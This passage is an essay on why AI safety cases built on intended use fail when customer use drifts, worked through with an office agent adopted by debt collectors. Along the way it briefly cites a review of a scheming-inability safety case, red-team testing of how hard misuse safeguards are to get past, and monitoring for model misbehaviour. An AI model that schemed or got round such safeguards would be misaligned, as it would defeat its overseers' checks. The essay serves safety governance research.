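| What stays open | Passengers, cargo, share of each road | Reason for the request, use of the answer | Whether the task is appropriate for an agent |

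An employer can set limits on an enterprise agent that are almost as firm as a vehicle's, like the check on recipients in Voroshilov's experiment. But to write such a check, the employer or integrator has to know the authorised purpose in more detail than "help with client communications".

### The defence of intent

Despite these failures, there are two good reasons to base a safety case on intended use.

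Stating a system's intended use helps to assign responsibility. If a provider clearly states what it designed a system for, a customer who uses it for something else can be asked to justify that decision. Medicine works partly this way in the United States, where drug companies test a medicine for particular conditions and doctors may lawfully prescribe it for others on their own judgment. Without this division of responsibility, a provider might have to answer for everything anyone does with its product, and could decide not to sell useful products.

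A safety case also depends on intended use because nobody can test every use. To be 95% confident that a use causes harm less than once in a million times, a tester needs about three million trials without any harm. A developer that wanted that confidence for every combination of 20 uses, five kinds of user and ten languages would need about three billion trials to cover all 1,000 combinations. By choosing an intended use, it can test only the combinations that matter most.

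European law accepts this defence if providers anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse and take measures that reflect the state of the art. Teichmann explains in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act's controls follow principles of precaution and proportionality, and do not require providers to prevent every possible harm.

A safety case relies on intended use both to predict how people will use a system and to divide responsibility for harm. A provider can correctly blame a customer for a harm and still misjudge how many harms there will be. The comparison with medicine also has limits, because a doctor who prescribes a drug off-label has years of training and can examine the patient, while most people who ask a chatbot about chest pain have no medical training.

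A provider has an incentive to define the intended use narrowly. A narrow definition makes the safety case easier to write because it leaves fewer hazards to consider, and the provider can still collect revenue from the uses it excludes. An exclusion is a believable prediction of how customers will use the system only if something enforces it or usage data shows that customers respect it. If an excluded use makes up a large part of the provider's sales, and the provider can see what customers are buying, it will struggle to argue that the use was unforeseeable.

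## How can a safety case be written for the use that actually occurs?

A provider that can see what its customers are buying can exclude the uses it didn't plan for. It can also limit what the system can do, measure how people use it, state in advance when its safety case lapses, or make safety claims that hold whatever the user intends. The last four remedies all help, but each misses some changes in use.

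Suppose a software firm sells small businesses an office agent, built on another company's model, that writes emails, arranges meetings and sends invoices. The firm's safety case covers those tasks. Debt collection agencies then find that the agent is good at writing to people who owe money, and within a year they are the firm's fastest-growing source of revenue. The agencies break no rules and don't want to misuse the product. But the people they write to never chose the agent, and some of them are ill, poor, or don't owe the money.

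### What would the safety case have to describe?

The firm can't recognise a change in use unless its safety case states which use it covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found no such description in Google DeepMind's case. The reviewers could not tell whether the case covered only the language model or also the tools, memory and guardrails around it. The case was for "internal deployment", but Google DeepMind did not make clear whether that meant all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not give full details of which teams would use the model, what they would use it for, or who would supervise them. The reviewers think gaps like these reflect the state of the whole field.

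*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes a template that would fill them. The safety case describes the "system-in-context", meaning the system and the environment it operates in. For the office agent, a short version might look like this.

| | Original description | With collection agencies |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model, email tool, contact list, invoice records | The same |
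| Users | Staff of small businesses | Staff of collection agencies |
| People who receive messages | Customers and suppliers who know the business | People who may dispute the debt or be in distress |
| Oversight | An employee reads most messages before they go out | Nobody reads most messages |

Only the first row stays the same, and it is the only row that a test of the model would cover.

Under the template, whoever approves the system must also be able to predict how the argument would change if the use changed. They keep a register of what they don't understand and record whether the decision depends on each item. If it does, they have to resolve the gap, justify relying on somebody else's understanding, or treat the gap as a reason not to decide. For the office agent, one such item would be who receives the messages. The template also includes a check for whether the argument works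 only because its writers drew the system's boundary too narrowly. For example, a safety case that ended at the client's outbox would look complete even though it left out every debtor.

Filling in the template for the paper's fictional company, RobotCorp, led to changes in the planned system and in the decision. But nobody had yet taken the paper's tests of understanding, so we don't know whether the template would improve a real decision.

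### Limits that software can enforce

Developers can program a self-driving vehicle to stay within its operational design domain, and an employer can restrict an agent's tools almost as firmly. The office agent's maker could let it write only to people in a client's records. This would stop it from emailing strangers, but a collection agency could still use it to email debtors, because they are the people in its records. Filtering the text would help little more, because a bakery's reminder to a café about an unpaid $300 invoice reads much like a collection agency's email about the same sum.

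It may be easier to check who the customer is. OpenAI offers some advanced capabilities only to people it has vetted, through its Daybreak programme for cyber defence and its Rosalind programme for the life sciences, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The office agent's maker could similarly ask new clients what business they are in, and switch off bulk messages for collection agencies until it has tested that use.

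Vetting reduces sales, since some customers will not wait for approval. It would also miss a hospital that bought the agent to arrange appointments and later used it to chase unpaid bills. Technical limits are generally effective against changes in use that the provider foresaw and software can recognise.

### Measuring the use mix

To find the changes it did not foresee, the provider has to look at what customers do, but it can read a sample of their messages instead of all of them. If 1% of messages concern debt collection, a random sample of about 9,500 is enough to estimate that share to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

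Sorting the sample correctly is harder. If a classifier identifies every debt-collection message but also mislabels 1% of the others as debt collection, the measured share will be about 2% when the true share is 1%. The provider can correct for this by having people check some of the labels. The provider also needs someone to examine the messages that fit no category, since an unexpected use will often be among them.

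Measurement alone doesn't prevent harm. A firm could accurately chart the growth of its debt collection business every month and respond only by hiring more salespeople.

### Claims that hold whatever the user intends

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate the harm from misuse instead of assuming that people will use an AI assistant as intended. Its hypothetical developer accepts that some people will try to use the assistant to cause large-scale harm, and argues that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm.

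The developer first estimates the risk if the assistant did not exist, which depends on how long people would persist with an attempt and how likely they would be to succeed. It then estimates the risk from an assistant with no safeguards. Next, it pays testers to find out how much time and effort somebody with harmful aims would need to get past the safeguards, and uses the results to calculate how far the safeguards lower that risk. The risk the assistant adds is the remaining risk minus the risk without the assistant.

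Suppose 1,000 people a year would make a serious attempt, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without the assistant. The expected number of successes would be 0.1 a year. If an assistant without safeguards raised the chance to 1 in 1,000, it would add 0.9 expected successes a year. If safeguards limited the chance to 1.2 in 10,000, the assistant would add only 0.02.

The developer keeps testing after release, because the safeguards may become less effective as more people try to misuse the assistant. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer needs a month (a figure they call arbitrary) to correct a problem, so it has to forecast the risk a month ahead. If the risk limit is 0.05 and the estimated risk is rising by 0.01 a month, the developer must start work when the estimate reaches 0.04. It can strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant.

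This is better than assuming good intentions, because evidence can change the estimate and the developer has promised to respond. But the estimate relies partly on experts' judgment of how much effort people would put into causing a disaster, and there is little data on that. The example also covers only novices and one route to large-scale harm, and it needs a separate claim that the assistant doesn't add to that kind of risk in any other way.

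A collection agency isn't trying to get past any safeguard, so the misuse estimate would not cover it. But the office agent's maker could make other claims that don't depend on intent, such as that the agent never threatens legal action unless an employee has approved the message. If the software enforces that rule, the claim holds for both the bakery and the agency. The maker can't guarantee in the same way that the agent writes only to people who owe money, because that depends on whether the client's records are right.

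### When should a safety case lapse?

A safety case can also set an expiry date or list events after which nobody may rely on it. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's case recommend that developers justify how long a case is valid and explain what observations would invalidate it. They were concerned that when a model stays below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, Google assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level either. But some capabilities that would undermine the case, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make products more useful, so Google's product teams have reason to build capabilities that, according to the case, its models lack.

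The office agent's maker has a similar problem with customers. Its sales staff are supposed to find new kinds of clients, so if they do their jobs well, actual use will move away from the use described in the safety case.

Most triggers that developers have published are based on time or capabilities. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the usual times for testing as before deployment, during training and after deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires stronger safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such a trigger can make a company act. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. A capability trigger would not help with the office agent, though,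 because the model that writes to debtors is the same one that arranged meetings.

A different definition of deployment would help. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. By that definition, using the office agent for debt collection is a new deployment and needs its own argument, even though nobody has released anything new. However, the paper covers only the developers of frontier models and leaves out firms that build products on those models, like the agent's maker.

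### Would a change of customers trigger a review at OpenAI?

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Full safety cases are still an "aspirational north star". According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI recommends that several senior managers review each safety case and that any of them be able to veto the run. It also recommends that the managers in charge of the run answer for the case in their performance reviews, and that the run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time.

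In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a policy for a model's whole life. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before release to customers. The reviewers consider both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence is insufficient. After release, AI agents and human staff look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or distillation, and for misbehavior by the model itself.

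These reviews depend on a model's stage, and the later checks look for abuse. A collection agency that signed up a month after release and broke no rules would trigger neither the reviews nor the later checks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) comes closer to a trigger based on use. It covers the risks that European and Californian law treat as systemic or catastrophic. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI reconsiders its report on each model at least every six months, and revises it if the model's capabilities change or new integrations raise the risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the framework is meant to satisfy, also lists a material change in a model's use as a reason to update the model's report.

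But the framework covers only very large harms, which OpenAI defines as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from one incident. A change in customers could therefore trigger a review if it made such an incident more likely, but a shift towards debt collection probably would not, even if the new customers frightened many people into paying money they did not owe.

### The office agent's first year

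The maker of the office agent would therefore have to write its own trigger. The company originally claims that fewer than six messages in a million cause serious harm, such as a large financial loss or the exposure of private information. Tests on emails, meetings and invoices suggested a rate of two in a million. The safety case lapses if any other single use reaches 5% of revenue or 2% of messages in a quarter.

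Collection agencies pay about seven times as much per message as other clients, and their share of messages doubles every quarter. The last column of the table uses a harm rate that the firm learns only later. The last two rows show what would happen if the firm did nothing.

| Quarter | Collection's share of messages | Collection's share of revenue | Serious harms per million messages, all uses |
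|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 5 |
| 2 | 1% | 6.6% | 8 |
| 3 | 2% | 12.5% | 14 |
| 4 | 4% | 22.6% | 26 |

Revenue crosses its threshold in the second quarter. The firm stops accepting new agencies and requires staff at existing ones to approve every message. It then lists the new hazards. The agent might write to the wrong person, pursue a debt that someone has already paid, or reveal a debt to the debtor's relative. It might threaten a lawsuit that the agency does not intend to bring, which American law forbids collectors to do. It might send a routine demand in reply to someone who has mentioned suicide.

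In 10,000 simulated cases, the agent causes serious harm six times, a rate of 600 per million. The firm adds three controls. The agent must stop when a person disputes the debt, an employee must approve any mention of legal action, and a human takes over if the person seems to be in distress. In a new trial of 100,000 cases, three end in serious harm, a rate of 30 per million. The firm can be 95% confident that the true rate in such cases is below 78 per million.

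The firm decides to accept agencies again, with a separate claim that fewer than 100 collection messages per million cause serious harm. If it kept a single average, growth in harmless invoices could hide growing harm to debtors. The firm should not decide alone whether 100 is acceptable, because the agencies benefit while the debtors bear the risk. Knowing how often human collectors cause the same harms would help with that decision. The firm should also compare its simulations with real complaints, since real debtors may react in ways that nobody simulated.

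Revenue triggered the review, but only after the original claim had become false. At 600 harms per million, that happened once collection passed about 0.7% of messages. The firm could not have calculated a better threshold in advance because it did not know how dangerous the untested use was. A more cautious rule would require a review before the firm signs its first client in any new line of work where the agent writes to the public.

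Acting early was also cheaper. If the firm had given up debt collection in the second quarter, it would have lost 6.6% of its revenue. Two quarters later it would have lost 22.6%, and it might already have hired staff and rented computing power in expectation of that income. The EU's AI Act would not have forced the decision, because its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not collecting their debts.

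### Could revenue serve as an early warning?

In the example, revenue crossed its threshold one quarter before the number of messages did. A lower threshold for messages could have given the firm the same warning, but only if it could sort them by subject. The firm always knows its revenue because it sends the bills, even if a client forbids it to read any messages. Clients also usually sign a contract before they send messages, which gives the firm some time to run tests.

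Revenue is a poor warning sign for uses that bring in little money. If the agencies paid a seventh as much per message as other clients, they would provide only 0.6% of revenue in the fourth quarter, but the harm to debtors would be the same. The spread of health questions on ChatGPT is a real example. A revenue trigger could have missed much of it because people on the free plan paid nothing.

Billing records also show who the customer is, but not what they use the AI for. The firm can easily recognise a collection agency from its name, but a hospital that starts using the AI to chase unpaid bills is still listed as the same customer. A sudden rise in the hospital's spending might prompt the firm to ask why.

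A rise in revenue from a new source is therefore a good reason to investigate, but steady revenue is weak evidence that use has stayed the same. If each new line of business triggered a safety review, sales staff might avoid one by recording the agencies as "financial services", so someone outside the sales team should assign the categories.

### Who could hold the data?

Clients may object that measuring their use invades their privacy. The provider needs only totals, so a client could run the classifier on its own machines and report only the number of messages in each category. Some clients will still refuse, and they may use the product differently from those who agree. Suppose the provider can classify 40% of its messages and finds that 1% of those concern debt collection. The true share of all messages could be from 0.4% to 60.4%, because the other 60% are unclassified. If the safety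 case holds only at the lower end of that range, the provider should tighten the agent's permissions for the clients it cannot measure.

The company that developed the underlying model sees even less, because other firms stand between it and the users. Contracts could require each firm in the chain to report totals to its supplier. Customers also lack information about the model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* finds that they would benefit from a "component safety case" for the model, which they could build into their own, but that frontier developers do not currently provide one. If the developer had stated which uses and tools it had tested, the office agent's maker would have known from the start that nobody had tested the model for debt collection.

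Companies also keep secret how much revenue each use brings in, since a competitor could learn from it which customers to approach. For confidential evidence in general, the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case suggest that the developer state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted reviewers see it under controlled conditions. The office agent's maker could announce that a new use had crossed its threshold without publishing the amount, and an auditor could check the announcement against the bills. Auditors already examine revenue, so they would mainly need agreed definitions of each use.

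A developer that sets its own triggers can set them loosely. The office agent's maker could choose a threshold of 50% of revenue, or label demands for money "payment reminders" and so count them as invoices. This would be harder if it had to publish its thresholds and definitions before launch, explain how they follow from the estimated harm, and get an outsider's agreement to change them. An outsider could not repeat a full review every time. Six people spent three months on the review of Google DeepMind's case, at about a day a week each, and collection's share of messages would have doubled in that time. Checking whether a figure has crossed a published threshold is much quicker.

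Outside researchers working inside the developer could do such checks. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The evaluators would work continuously, report in detail at least every three months, and have a clear way to escalate problems. But GovAI's three priority areas concern how developers use AI internally, so the evaluators would also need to cover customers' use.

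OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised. If evaluators have to negotiate for access to safety systems, they are unlikely to get the sales figures soon.

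Cloud platforms and insurers could also hold some of the data. A platform knows how much each customer spends on a model, but it profits from the same sales as the developer. An insurer that covers the office agent's maker against lawsuits has a better incentive to get accurate figures, because it loses money if the maker understates a dangerous use. It can demand those figures before it sets a premium.

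A regulator could require AI developers to report what their customers do with their models. We know about Waymo's empty miles only because California makes robotaxi companies report them, and no AI developer has to file anything similar about its customers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to gain access to models and the need for independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in current regulation.
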